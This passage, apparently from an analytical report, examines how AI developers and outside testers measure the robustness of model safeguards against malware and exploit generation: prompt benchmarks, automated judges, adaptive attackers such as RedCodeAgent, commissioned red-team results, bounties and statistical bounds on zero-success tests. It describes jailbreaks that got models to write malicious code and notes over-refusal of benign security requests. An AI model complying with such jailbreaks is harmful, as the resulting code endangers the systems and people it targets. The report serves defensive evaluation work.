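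Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, tried to fix this by sorting existing prompts. They took 3,133 prompts from four public sets and had five language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, label each one as a request for code or for knowledge. They used the majority label for each prompt and, after further filtering, kept 1,554 requests for code and a comparison set of 388 requests for knowledge.

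Young and Moody measured agreement among the labellers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They report a kappa of 0.876, which by convention counts as "almost perfect", and unanimous labels on 69.3% of the prompts.

These two figures cannot both be right if all five models labelled every prompt. Five models form ten pairs, and a single dissenter leaves six pairs in agreement. So even if only one model dissented on each of the other 30.7% of prompts, the average agreement between pairs would be 0.693 + 0.307 × 0.6, or about 0.877. With two labels, chance alone produces agreement at least half the time, so the highest possible kappa is

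(0.877 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.75

Missing votes might explain the discrepancy, for instance if one of the models declined to label some of the more alarming prompts. A kappa of 0.75 would still be respectable, and it is fairly easy to tell a request for a program from a request for an explanation. But the labellers were all language models, so the statistic measures how well they agree with one another, not with a malware analyst. Young and Moody's own review lists the lack of human labels for comparison as a gap in the field.

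Their review also mentions their unpublished experiment on thirteen coding models. The models refused nearly all requests for harmful knowledge but a smaller share of requests for malicious code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. If this result holds up, the pattern is backwards for malware, where refusing to write code matters more than refusing to share knowledge. However, the knowledge prompts in the bank all come from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that covers much more than computing, so some of the gap may reflect the topic of the request.

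### How a program decides whether the model failed

Once a model has answered, something has to score the answer. Researchers have used four main methods, and each has a characteristic error.

| Method | What it checks | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal label | Whether the model declined | Counting useless code as harmful |
| Language model as judge | Whether the answer appears to do what the prompt asked | Accepting incomplete or abstract code |
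| Antivirus detection | Whether security products recognise the code | Missing malware that is new |
| Execution in a sandbox | Whether the code had the intended effect | Covering only tasks for which someone has written a check |

A crude way to label refusals is to search for stock phrases such as an apology. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *RedCodeAgent* when they tested an automated attacker on RMCBench's prompts. They counted every answer without such a phrase as a successful attack, so an answer based on a misreading of the request would have counted too.

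RMCBench used GPT-4 to sort the answers into refusals, harmful answers and unclear ones. Sorting 5,203 answers took 9.8 hours and cost $152.80, or about three cents per answer. Two authors then checked a sample of 269 by hand. Chen and colleagues report a weighted accuracy of 96.2%, but the human checkers agreed with GPT-4 on 237 of the 269 answers, or 88%.

Most of the disagreements were over answers that people had labelled unclear. There were 38 of these, some of them fragments of malicious code too incomplete to mean anything, and GPT-4 labelled 27 of the 38 as harmful. GPT-4 correctly identified all 60 real refusals, so RMCBench's refusal rates are fairly sound, but an answer that wasn't a refusal did not necessarily contain usable malware.

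RedCode-Gen used GPT-4 to score each program from 0, for a refusal, to 5, for code that included everything the prompt described. It also used a compiler to test whether the code ran, and submitted the code to VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus products.

Results differed widely between these measures. Working as an agent, GPT-4 refused 11.3% of the prompts, and the judge scored its accuracy at 66.9%, but antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged its code on only nine of 160 prompts (5.6%). No other model's code was flagged on more prompts. Mistral-7B, a small open model, refused nothing and scored 75.3% with the judge, but its code was flagged on just two prompts.

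Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that malware from language models was still far less malicious than malware written by people. That may have been true in 2024, but the antivirus figures are weak evidence for it. Antivirus products are best at recognising code that resembles known malware, so they might miss a newly written program. A low score could mean that the code was harmless or that the products missed harmful code, which would be worse for defenders. Testing new human-written malware in the same way would have helped to show which explanation was right.

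In the agent runs, each model could see the judge's score and comments and then revise its code. With this feedback, Mistral-7B's score rose from 46.3% to 75.3%. Some of that increase probably came from better code, but some may have come from tailoring the code to the judge's criteria. GPT-3.5 refused 87.5% of the prompts when asked directly but only 30.6% when it worked as an agent, so a refusal rate measured in a chat window may be a poor guide to how often the same model refuses in a coding tool.

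Running code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no lasting damage, gives the clearest answer. The other half of RedCode, RedCode-Exec, asks agents to carry out risky operations such as deleting a system file. A script then checks whether the file is gone. The result shows whether the agent refused, tried and failed, or succeeded. This distinguishes a model whose safeguards held from one that lacked the skill, which a refusal label alone cannot do.

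Guo and colleagues used these checks only for running risky code. For writing malware they relied on the judge, explaining that unit tests for such open-ended software are complex. ExploitBench, the exploit-writing benchmark from the first section, shows that the problem can be solved. According to Anthropic, mechanical checks grade every stage of an exploit, and the benchmark repeats them with the program's memory arranged differently so that a hard-coded answer gets no credit. For ransomware, a test folder of files would be enough. A worm would need a small network of dummy machines, which would take more work but only have to be built once.

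### Whether the code works

In November 2025, researchers at the security company Netskope ran scripts that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written to detect whether a program was running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that analysts can use to study malware. The scripts worked in some environments but often failed in others, and Netskope considered them too unreliable for malware that has to operate without human help. In early tests, GPT-5 wrote much more reliable code, but its safeguards were harder to get past.

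Netskope tested one narrow function, so its results are limited evidence about complete malware. But they illustrate that a model can comply with a malicious request without giving useful help. They also suggest that poor code quality is only a temporary protection. Mythos 5 can now write working exploits for a modern browser engine with its safeguards off, so a developer can't count on a jailbroken model failing to produce working code.

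Guo and colleagues made a more limited check in *RedCodeAgent*. A language model judged the answers to RedCode-Gen's prompts, and people then reviewed the ones it counted as successful attacks. They agreed with 90.5% of these judgments. The judge's common mistakes were accepting incomplete malicious code and outlines that described a program without implementing it.

That level of agreement is reassuring, but the standard for success was low. Guo and colleagues counted "incomplete code" as a success and described most of the successful answers as "valid attack prototypes", which fall some way short of malware a criminal could deploy. The reviewers also looked only at answers the judge had counted as successes, so their check could not reveal harmful code the judge had missed.

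### How current models do on a fixed set

The models tested in RMCBench and RedCode are now outdated. A more recent comparison comes from Scale, a company that red-teams models for AI developers, businesses and public bodies. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a September 2026 run in which six models each received 1,849 prompts. People wrote all the prompts, which covered eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate.

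A language model judged the answers, counting one as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, gave violating answers to 44% of the prompts, or roughly 810. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%, or at most 18 prompts each.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Its developer cannot monitor what people do with their copies or close an account, and an attacker can remove any safety classifier that comes with the model. So the gap between 44% and 1% may reflect the defences around the closed models as well as their training. Open models also limit how much any closed model's safeguards can achieve, because an attacker who gets a refusal can switch to an open model if it is good enough for the job.

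Scale has a commercial interest in showing that models differ and that testing matters. The result is still plausible, since it fits developers' recent investment in cyber safeguards. A bigger limitation is that every prompt was a single request. Scale itself recommends testing models as coding agents that write and run code, and having cybersecurity experts judge what they build. A score under 1% therefore doesn't show what the best two models would do in a hundred-step task, or with a person who kept trying, as the UK AI Security Institute's testers did with Fable 5.

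A model can also achieve a low violation rate by refusing everything. Scale guards against this by writing four versions of the same topic and checking that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Ideally, every published violation rate would come with an over-refusal rate from matching harmless prompts, since a security team choosing a model needs both.

### Attackers that adapt

A fixed prompt set tests the model once on each prompt. RedCodeAgent, the automated attacker that Guo and colleagues built, adapts after a failure, more like a person would. It sends a request to a code agent and checks the result. If the attack failed, it rewrites the request or applies one of several published jailbreak methods, then tries again, for up to 35 steps. It also records successful attacks and looks up the three most similar ones before starting a new task.

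OpenCodeInterpreter, one of the agents tested, produced malicious code for 9.4% of RedCode-Gen's prompts when given them unchanged. The best single jailbreak method raised this to 35.6%, and RedCodeAgent raised it to 59.1%. The rate for a second agent, based on the ReAct framework, rose from 65.6% to 81.5%.

OpenCodeInterpreter looked much safer than the other model on the fixed prompts alone, with a lead of 56 percentage points. Against an attacker that adapted, its lead fell to 22 points, so the fixed set had badly overstated the difference. A developer who used only fixed prompts to choose between two sets of safeguards could easily overestimate the difference in the same way.

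Some of the jailbreak methods made the attack less effective. One reduced OpenCodeInterpreter's refusals from 90% to 77% but produced no malicious code. Researchers who measured only refusals would have recorded this as a successful jailbreak.

The agents in this study are old and lacked the layered classifiers that now protect the strongest models. Guo and colleagues did test two freely available defences, LlamaFirewall and LlamaGuard, on RedCode-Exec's risky operations. LlamaFirewall left RedCodeAgent's success rate unchanged at 72.5%, and LlamaGuard reduced it to 71.1%. Both are general-purpose tools, so these results don't show how a classifier trained specifically on cyber misuse would perform.

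Anthropic's automated attacker, with its 400-turn conversations and its ability to rewind, gives a better idea of that. Anthropic reported that the attacker completed about 5% of its tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7. Fable 5 has the most capable underlying model of the three, so its safeguards probably explain the low figure.

The 5% success rate might not hold for outside attackers, because Anthropic had trained the cyber classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated red-teamers. If the attacker in the final test used similar methods, an outsider with a different approach might succeed more often. The tasks also varied in difficulty and some were very simple, so a 5% success rate could mean a few trivial programs or something more serious.

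The 57% for Opus 4.8 also matters because that model was publicly available at the same time, so a criminal with a task it could handle had little reason to spend weeks attacking Fable 5. Strong safeguards on the best model therefore protect mainly against attacks that only that model can carry out. To measure that protection, a tester would need tasks that Opus 4.8 cannot complete, but such tasks make it harder to tell a successful block from a lack of skill.

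Other automated attackers are meant for different problems. OpenAI's GPT-Red, for example, is mainly for finding prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a file or web page take over an assistant, so its results provide little information about malware.

### What machines do well and what is left for specialists

The main advantage of automation is that it can repeat the same prompt many times. A model's answers vary, so a single attempt can easily miss a failure. If a model complies with a certain request one time in ten, one attempt has a 10% chance of catching this, while 20 attempts have an 88% chance. RMCBench collected only one answer per prompt from each model, even though further attempts would have cost very little.

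Automated testing is also well suited to checking for regressions. After loosening a classifier to reduce over-refusal, a developer can rerun thousands of old prompts overnight to see whether anything harmful now gets through. No team of specialists could do this for every update. Developers could also include adaptive attacks in these checks, since RedCodeAgent took about two minutes per case on RedCode-Exec, and 91% of its successes against OpenCodeInterpreter came within four steps. Developers shouldn't pay specialists to find failures that automated testing finds quickly.

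Judging how much an output would help an attacker is harder to automate. RMCBench drew its requests from malware already popular on GitHub, and RedCode-Gen drew its own from well-studied malware families. A model that reproduces one of these programs has broken the rules, but it may have given the user nothing they couldn't find with a search engine. An analyst who knows what is already available can recognise the rarer cases where the model adds something new, such as adapting a known program to a particular victim's systems. The automated judges in these studies checked whether the code matched the prompt, not how much it would help an attacker.

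Specialists are also needed to find new attack methods. RedCodeAgent's success rate against OpenCodeInterpreter on RedCode-Exec rose from 65.7% with one tool to 72.5% with five, then fell to 71.8% with seven and 69.0% with eight, so adding more known methods had stopped helping. A person who studies how a particular classifier behaves may think of an approach that no existing tool uses, and once it works, an automated attacker can try it on every task in the set.

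This division may not last. RedCodeAgent ran on GPT-4o-mini, which was a small model even in 2024. Replacing it with the larger GPT-4o raised the success rate only slightly, from 72.5% to 74.1%, but today's models are far more capable than either, and one of them might invent attacks as well as combine them. Developers could test this by giving an automated attacker and a team of specialists the same tasks, safeguards and number of days, and comparing which failures each found.

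## Commissioned tests by specialist firms and the UK AI Security Institute

Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had several specialist firms and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) try to break the model's cyber safeguards, and it published a short account of each one's results. These testers worked under individual arrangements, unlike the crowd in Anthropic's bounty with the red-teaming company Gray Swan. They obtained forbidden answers within hours and a complete exploit after days of work. Anthropic mentions a malware task in only one of the published results.

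### Tasks that older models could complete

Besides ransomware and worms, Anthropic's task set covered exploiting vulnerabilities and compromising a target system. Some tasks needed only a few tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file, while others needed long interactions. The firms had to get the model to complete a whole task, so code for one step of a ransomware attack would presumably not have counted.

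Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had stopped the model. If a model without safeguards completes a task in 80% of attempts, for example, one failure with the safeguards on is weak evidence that they worked, because the model would have failed one time in five anyway. But if the attempts are independent, the probability of ten failures in a row from lack of skill alone is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

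The 80% figure is invented, because Anthropic gives no success rates for the older models on these tasks. The argument also depends on the jailbreak leaving the model's skill intact, and some jailbreaks don't. OpenAI checks for this loss, which it calls capability degradation, when it rates a jailbreak. If an attack confuses the model so badly that it can no longer write working code, the tester records a failure that the classifiers didn't cause, and a version of the attack that preserves the model's skill might succeed.

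### What each tester achieved

AISI chose its own tests. Within hours, it obtained single answers on topics such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On agentic tasks, its jailbreak sometimes got the model to perform several malicious steps, but did not reliably get it to complete the whole task. AISI was still modifying the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model, and thought the changes might make complete tasks possible.

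Trajectory Labs is the only one of these testers that Anthropic credits with a complete exploit. It got the stand-in model, Opus 4.8, to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. It also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but each jailbreak worked only on its own task. The firm spent about five more days trying to build a universal jailbreak from a published technique. It got some single answers and made limited progress on agentic tasks, but did not find a universal jailbreak.

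The Firefox exploit worked against the launch version of the safeguards. The firm needed five days just to adapt its attack to that version, so the exploit took longer than that in total, but Anthropic doesn't give the full figure. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* is slightly misleading because it gives five days as the time the exploit took. It also adds that the exploit involved an earlier version of the safeguards, which could suggest that the launch version was immune.

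10a Labs spent its 20 hours trying to make ransomware and failed. The firm noticed that the classifiers responded not only to risky keywords but also to the broader pattern of an attack, once enough of its pieces had appeared together. Detecting ransomware requires this kind of safeguard because many of its components have innocent uses. A classifier that looked only at separate pieces would either miss the attack or block people who write backup software. But if the classifiers need several pieces to recognise the pattern, the model has presumably already written some of them.

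The firm ALICE could not get Opus 4.8 to complete any of its tasks, though it found the safeguards blocked marginal dual-use requests inconsistently. This is mainly a nuisance for defenders, who can't predict which requests will go through. The last tester, a partner Anthropic doesn't name, sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about attack planning, exploit development and defence evasion, both plain and with 30 public jailbreaks. The model complied with none of them, and the partner rated its safeguards the most robust of any model it had tested.

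| Tester | Model and safeguards | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5, launch version | A few hours, then about two days | Single answers within hours; later some steps of agentic tasks; no reliable complete task; testing unfinished at release |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an existing attack; about five more on a universal jailbreak | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
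| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, according to SC Media | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not disclosed | Inconsistent blocking of marginal requests; no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5, launch version | Not disclosed | 0% compliance with single harmful requests |

In the tests shown in the table, well-known jailbreaks did not work on Fable 5's safeguards, but a skilled team with its own methods could get single answers quickly. Getting a model to complete a difficult offensive task took days, and most testers never managed it.

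There is less evidence about malware. The 20 hours at 10a Labs are the only published effort on a named malware task, and worms don't appear in any of the results. Anthropic doesn't identify the simpler tasks that Trajectory Labs completed, so one or more of them may have involved malicious code.

### Why the results may flatter the safeguards

Both the unnamed partner and AISI tested single requests against the launch safeguards, but the partner's result was 0% and AISI succeeded within hours. The likely explanation is that the partner used public jailbreaks, which Anthropic could have prepared for, while AISI developed its own. A score against public jailbreaks helps rule out success by low-effort attackers, but it provides very little evidence about the kind of attacker AISI was imitating.

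A rate of 0% is also hard to interpret without the partner's request count, which Anthropic doesn't publish. If a tester sees no successes in *n* independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. So after 300 requests without a success, the true rate could still be about 1%.

It also does not pair the result with a set of harmless requests. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, as saying that Fable 5 rejected anything even tangentially related to security, including a request to read a blog post. The security researcher Matt Suiche said that asking for "secure code" triggered the safeguards. These are anecdotes from the first days after release, but safeguards this sensitive would score well on almost any set of harmful requests.

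The stand-in creates a different problem, because Opus 4.8 is far worse at writing exploits than Fable 5's underlying model. In Anthropic's Firefox evaluation, which asks a model to turn known crashes into working exploits, Opus 4.8 produced a full exploit in 8.8% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. Anthropic's wording suggests that the Trajectory Labs task came from this evaluation. If it did, Opus 4.8 would usually have failed it even without safeguards, unless the firm worked on an unusually easy vulnerability. Some failures on the stand-in might therefore reflect a lack of skill, which the choice of tasks was supposed to rule out.

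The stand-in's weakness also makes the one success look less serious than it might be. A criminal who wanted an exploit from Opus 4.8 could attack the public version, which has looser safeguards. If the same attack had worked on Fable 5, it might have produced exploits about ten times as often. Trajectory Labs' result doesn't show whether the attack would have worked there, because the two models have different probes.

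Finally, Anthropic set the tasks for most of the firms, decided what to publish, and wrote the summaries. Only AISI's findings appear in the tester's own words and with the tester's own caveats. The other firms might have added caveats too. Anthropic did publish unflattering results, including AISI's quick success, so it didn't select only good news. A short statement from each firm would still be better evidence than Anthropic's summary.

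### AISI's tests of OpenAI's models

AISI had already broken the safeguards on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, more thoroughly. OpenAI's system card for that model reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query in the test, including in multi-turn agentic tasks. OpenAI had supplied those queries, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also notes, so "universal" here means that the jailbreak worked on all of them. OpenAI doesn't say how many queries there were or how many concerned malware.

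The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's hardest cyber tasks and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 may therefore have unlocked abilities that another developer considered too dangerous for general release, provided the jailbreak left the model's skill intact.

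OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards afterwards. It then asked AISI to check them, but the version it supplied had a configuration problem, so AISI could not confirm that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI also ran separate campaigns with outside red-teamers, who tried priority prompts on high-severity cyber misuse, including long agentic tasks. This helped OpenAI confirm that later configurations resisted earlier jailbreaks. The launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from the campaigns.

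This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed what those testers had found, but it does not make up for the missing check by AISI. A team that has just built a universal jailbreak is the most likely to know how to get around the repair. OpenAI released the model without that check, which suggests the schedule left too little time for a retest.

OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, describes the safeguard tests as more intensive than for any earlier release, with outside testers and over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, reduces the weakness and tests again.

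The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card, writes that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long agentic tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI addressed the specific attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

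If Penligent's summary is accurate, these results are more worrying than anything in the published account of Fable 5. A universal jailbreak that works on agentic tasks without weakening the model gives an attacker almost everything the safeguards are meant to withhold. AISI's repeated success also suggests that blocking individual attacks did not remove the underlying weakness.

OpenAI accordingly changed its approach for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, by also training the model itself to resist jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, it had concentrated on system-level defences, including classifiers that read the model's activations. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the version of GPT-5.6 used for comparison.

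That comparison exaggerates the improvement. According to the OpenAI system card for Astra, attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so the older models were bound to do badly. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra did well only because it had trained on similar prompts. The figures cover only the model's own refusals, without the production classifiers.

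### Later tests of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities, but only in source code. Anthropic first gave this permission to Claude Opus 5, whose safeguards otherwise matched Fable 5's, according to the Opus 5 system card. Fable 5.1 still blocks vulnerability finding in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to work without the source code.

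The new policy immediately affected how outside tests were scored. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. It reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. In one of them, the model had found and fixed a vulnerability, which Anthropic now allows.

In the other ten sessions, by Anthropic's account, Fable 5.1 supplied only material that its policy permits, such as fixes, explanations and small utilities. Six of these sessions produced no working exploit. The other four produced one, but only after the testers brought in a second, less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic concluded that the testers had not obtained a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Trajectory Labs also found no universal jailbreak.

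Reasonable people could score those four sessions differently. Anthropic has a good argument that a model should not fail a test for explaining how to fix a bug. But an attacker cares only about getting a working exploit, and can use any number of models to get it. The important question is whether the weaker model needed Fable 5.1's help. Anthropic says it would expect less capable models to do about as well unaided, but it reports no test of this. An easy test would be to give the weaker model the same four tasks without Fable 5.1's help and count how many it completes.

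10a Labs sent Fable 5.1 over 6,700 prompts, some automated and some manual, and got nothing that an attacker could weaponise. Gray Swan wrote its own set of tasks independently, which the June tests had mostly lacked. It ran its automated attacker, Shade, on 24 files of code with known vulnerabilities. The model identified flaws and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them, both of which Anthropic permits, but it produced no working exploits. Gray Swan also asked 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and obtained useful information on only two, both dual-use.

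By the 3/*n* rule, zero successes on 100 harmful questions is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. Gray Swan's result is more informative than the unnamed partner's zero because the number of questions is public. But a knowledge test is a poor guide to malware risk, which lies in obtaining a working program.

The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra are harder to assess because OpenAI reveals less about them. Four private red-teaming firms attacked the model and its safeguards, but OpenAI doesn't name them or say how long they worked, how many attempts they made or what tasks they tried. It does say that they had a special testing API, which gave them unusually good access. The API let them see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, so they could look for weak points more systematically than an ordinary user. The firms also knew the system from testing several earlier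 OpenAI models.

None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. An attack first had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI then measured how much skill the model retained, first on a small part of ExploitBench (the browser exploit benchmark) and then on the full version for the severity rating. Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench with its safeguards off, so if a jailbroken Astra scores badly, either a safeguard has blocked it or the jailbreak has reduced its ability. OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of the vulnerabilities in training, but that doesn't matter for this comparison. The benchmark therefore serves the same purpose as Anthropic's tasks for older models.

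The firms found no jailbreaks that met these criteria, but they may have found attacks that unlocked only a few forbidden answers or impaired the model too much for it to finish an exploit. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development, and it introduced countermeasures. Its internal team could read Astra's chain of thought and the safeguard policies, which the outside firms apparently could not. This may explain the difference, but the outside result alone would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

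ExploitBench also measures only exploits, so a jailbreak that produced excellent ransomware but mediocre browser exploits might rank low or not register at all.

| Model | Outside testers | Effort disclosed | Result | Changes reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI; unnamed red-teamers | Six hours for AISI's jailbreak | Universal jailbreak, including agentic tasks | Several safeguard updates; AISI could not verify the final version |
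| GPT-5.6 | UK AISI and others | "Within hours" for some jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks in every round, according to Penligent | OpenAI countered the reported attacks |
| Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, Gray Swan | 74 hours and 6,500 requests; 6,700 prompts; none for Gray Swan | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone | None linked to these tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four unnamed firms | None | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | Countermeasures for jailbreaks that OpenAI found itself |

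AISI took part in testing GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, and found some kind of jailbreak each time. The published safeguard tests of Fable 5.1 and Astra include no AISI results, so their cleaner records may be due to better safeguards, the absence of the most successful tester, or both.

### Hours to the first jailbreak

How long each model lasted is a sensible thing to measure, since the developers mainly hope to slow attackers down. A defence that takes an expert two weeks to break will deter many criminals who would not be deterred by one that takes two hours.

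But the times reported for different tests don't measure the same result. AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 produced a universal jailbreak that worked on agentic tasks, while its "few hours" on Fable 5 produced answers to single questions. GPT-5.5's safeguards had therefore failed much more completely after a similar amount of time. AISI itself warned against comparing models by these times. It had needed to adapt its methods substantially to long agentic tasks, so it considered its time on Fable 5 neither a measure of relative robustness nor directly comparable with its other tests.

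The testers' starting points also differ. Trajectory Labs already had an attack when it began its five days of work on the Firefox exploit. The firms that tested Astra knew OpenAI's habits from years of experience, or at least from several releases, and they could see which safeguard had stopped them. An outsider with an ordinary account would need longer to find the same weakness. Published figures also rarely distinguish working time from calendar time, so 74 hours could mean nine days for one person or two days for a team of five.

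Failed attempts are especially easy to misread. The 20 hours that 10a Labs spent on ransomware are a lower limit, because the firm stopped before anything broke. Suppose, for simplicity, that a team is equally likely to succeed in any hour, and that a success takes *m* hours on average. The probability of getting through *T* hours without one is then

e^(−*T*/*m*)

For *T* = 20, this falls below 5% only if *m* is less than about 6.7 hours, so the 20 hours rule out ransomware jailbreaks that take such a team less time than that on average, but not ones that take ten hours. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours without getting a complete exploit from Fable 5.1, which rules out an average below about 25 hours.

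The assumption of equal chances is crude, because testers get more productive as they learn but also run out of ideas. The calculation is still useful for showing that a good team failing for a day or two doesn't prove much.

Computer time is also hard to compare. OpenAI reported over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for GPT-5.6 and an estimated 200,000 for Astra. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean less effort, because it covers only one measured part of the work and leaves out the computing that the attacking models used. OpenAI also says that its attackers had become more efficient, so an hour of searching is now a more demanding test.

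The time to the first jailbreak, even if measured perfectly, reflects only the effort of finding it. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, they can sell or publish it, and the next user may need only minutes. With a task-specific jailbreak, the work must be repeated for each new task, so Trajectory Labs' failure to generalise its attacks is probably more reassuring than the number of days it spent.

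The fairest comparisons keep the team and the tasks the same and change only the safeguards. Anthropic nearly did this when it brought Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs back to test Fable 5.1 with tasks from the earlier tests. Trajectory Labs had obtained a complete exploit despite the June safeguards but could not get one from Fable 5.1 alone in September, even though it knew the system better. This suggests the safeguards improved, but the comparison is imperfect because the firm attacked Opus 4.8 in June and Fable 5.1 itself in September.

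## Bounties and competitions

A developer that offers a bounty pays only the testers who get the model to produce something harmful, whereas contracted testers earn money for their time regardless of the result. Bounties therefore shift the risk of failure from the developer to the testers, which affects who takes part and what the developer learns.

An open bounty can attract people no developer would have thought to hire, which is useful because nobody knows in advance who will think of a new attack. But participants must be able to afford to work for nothing. A malware analyst who charges by the hour has little reason to spend a week on a task that will probably earn no money, while a student or hobbyist might enjoy it. Bounties therefore tend to attract more people than contracts do, but each person spends much less time on the work.

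A tester on hourly pay also reports failures. 10a Labs kept track of the 20 hours it spent on ransomware, so Anthropic could publish the figure. A bounty hunter who gives up has no reason to write anything down. Near misses can go unreported for the same reason. Someone who gets a model through four steps of a five-step task has found a weakness, but can't claim a reward unless the rules allow for partial success.

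### The Gray Swan bounty

Anthropic's bounty with Gray Swan drew far more attempts than any other outside test Anthropic reported for Fable 5's release. Participants in the public arm attacked a stand-in, Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, while those in the private arm attacked Fable 5 itself.

Both arms took place on Gray Swan's platform, where the model worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The model could write and run code, which made this the right setting for testing malware generation. Participants could also write the model's standing instructions and send several prompts in one run.

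By 5 June 2026, four days before Fable 5's release, the public arm had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes represent on the order of 1,000 hours of effort. They produced two task-specific jailbreaks and no universal one. Both jailbreaks involved simpler tasks with more legitimate uses, and participants had to rework the request or build extra tooling for each task. Anthropic doesn't identify the tasks, but complete ransomware or a worm are unlikely to fit that description, so the two jailbreaks may not count as malware-generation failures.

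The private arm received 2,000 submissions, and none had succeeded when Anthropic switched it to hourly pay.

Besides the lack of API access and rewinding, Anthropic cautions that the private arm's verification requirements and short duration limited the number of attempts on Fable 5, the model it was about to release. As a result, only about 2% of all attempts were against Fable 5, and the rest were against a stand-in with a different probe.

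The ban on rewinding probably matters most on long tasks, because someone who is blocked at the fortieth step has to start again. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could rewind, completed about 5% of its short tasks against Fable 5, while the people in the private arm completed none. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one counts tasks and the other counts submissions, but they suggest the restrictions made the safeguards look somewhat stronger.

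Trajectory Labs also did better than the bounty participants on the same stand-in, with a Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks. Skill, access or both may explain the difference. The firm used a custom program to drive the model and refined its attack over many rounds, which would have been difficult under the bounty's rules.

### What zero successes can show

The figure of 100,000 attempts overstates how much work people did. The estimated thousand hours comes to an average of 36 seconds per attempt, which is barely enough time to write a careful prompt, let alone for an agent to build and test ransomware. Most attempts must have ended quickly, probably in a block, unless participants ran many at once. The estimate of hours is rough, but even 3,000 hours would average less than two minutes per attempt.

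For the private arm, the usual calculation starts by assuming that every submission has the same chance of success, *p*, and that the submissions are independent. The chance that all 2,000 fail is then (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0015

So the true success rate could be as high as 0.15% per submission. The shortcut 3/*n* comes from the same equation, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

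An attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. With a success rate of 0.15%, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 460 attempts, which would take less than five hours at the public arm's pace of 36 seconds each. At the same pace, the whole private arm would have taken 20 hours, no longer than 10a Labs spent on its one ransomware task. The private participants may have worked more slowly, and a "submission" may have been more polished than an "attempt", but Anthropic gives no hours for that arm.

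The submissions also weren't independent. People usually try many versions of an approach, and if the approach can't work, all the versions fail. Suppose the 2,000 submissions were variations on 50 ideas, each of which would either work or not. The private arm would then have tested only 50 ideas, and the upper bound would be about 6% per idea instead of 0.15% per submission. At that rate, an attacker with a dozen new ideas could have an even chance of success.

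People also learn as they go, so their chance of success changes. Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting its attack to the launch safeguards. Its chance of completing the exploit was presumably close to zero on the first day and much higher by the end. A test that stopped on the fourth day might have recorded hundreds of failures and a reassuringly low upper bound on the success rate. The bound describes the average of the attempts people made and is little guide to what a patient expert would achieve with more time.

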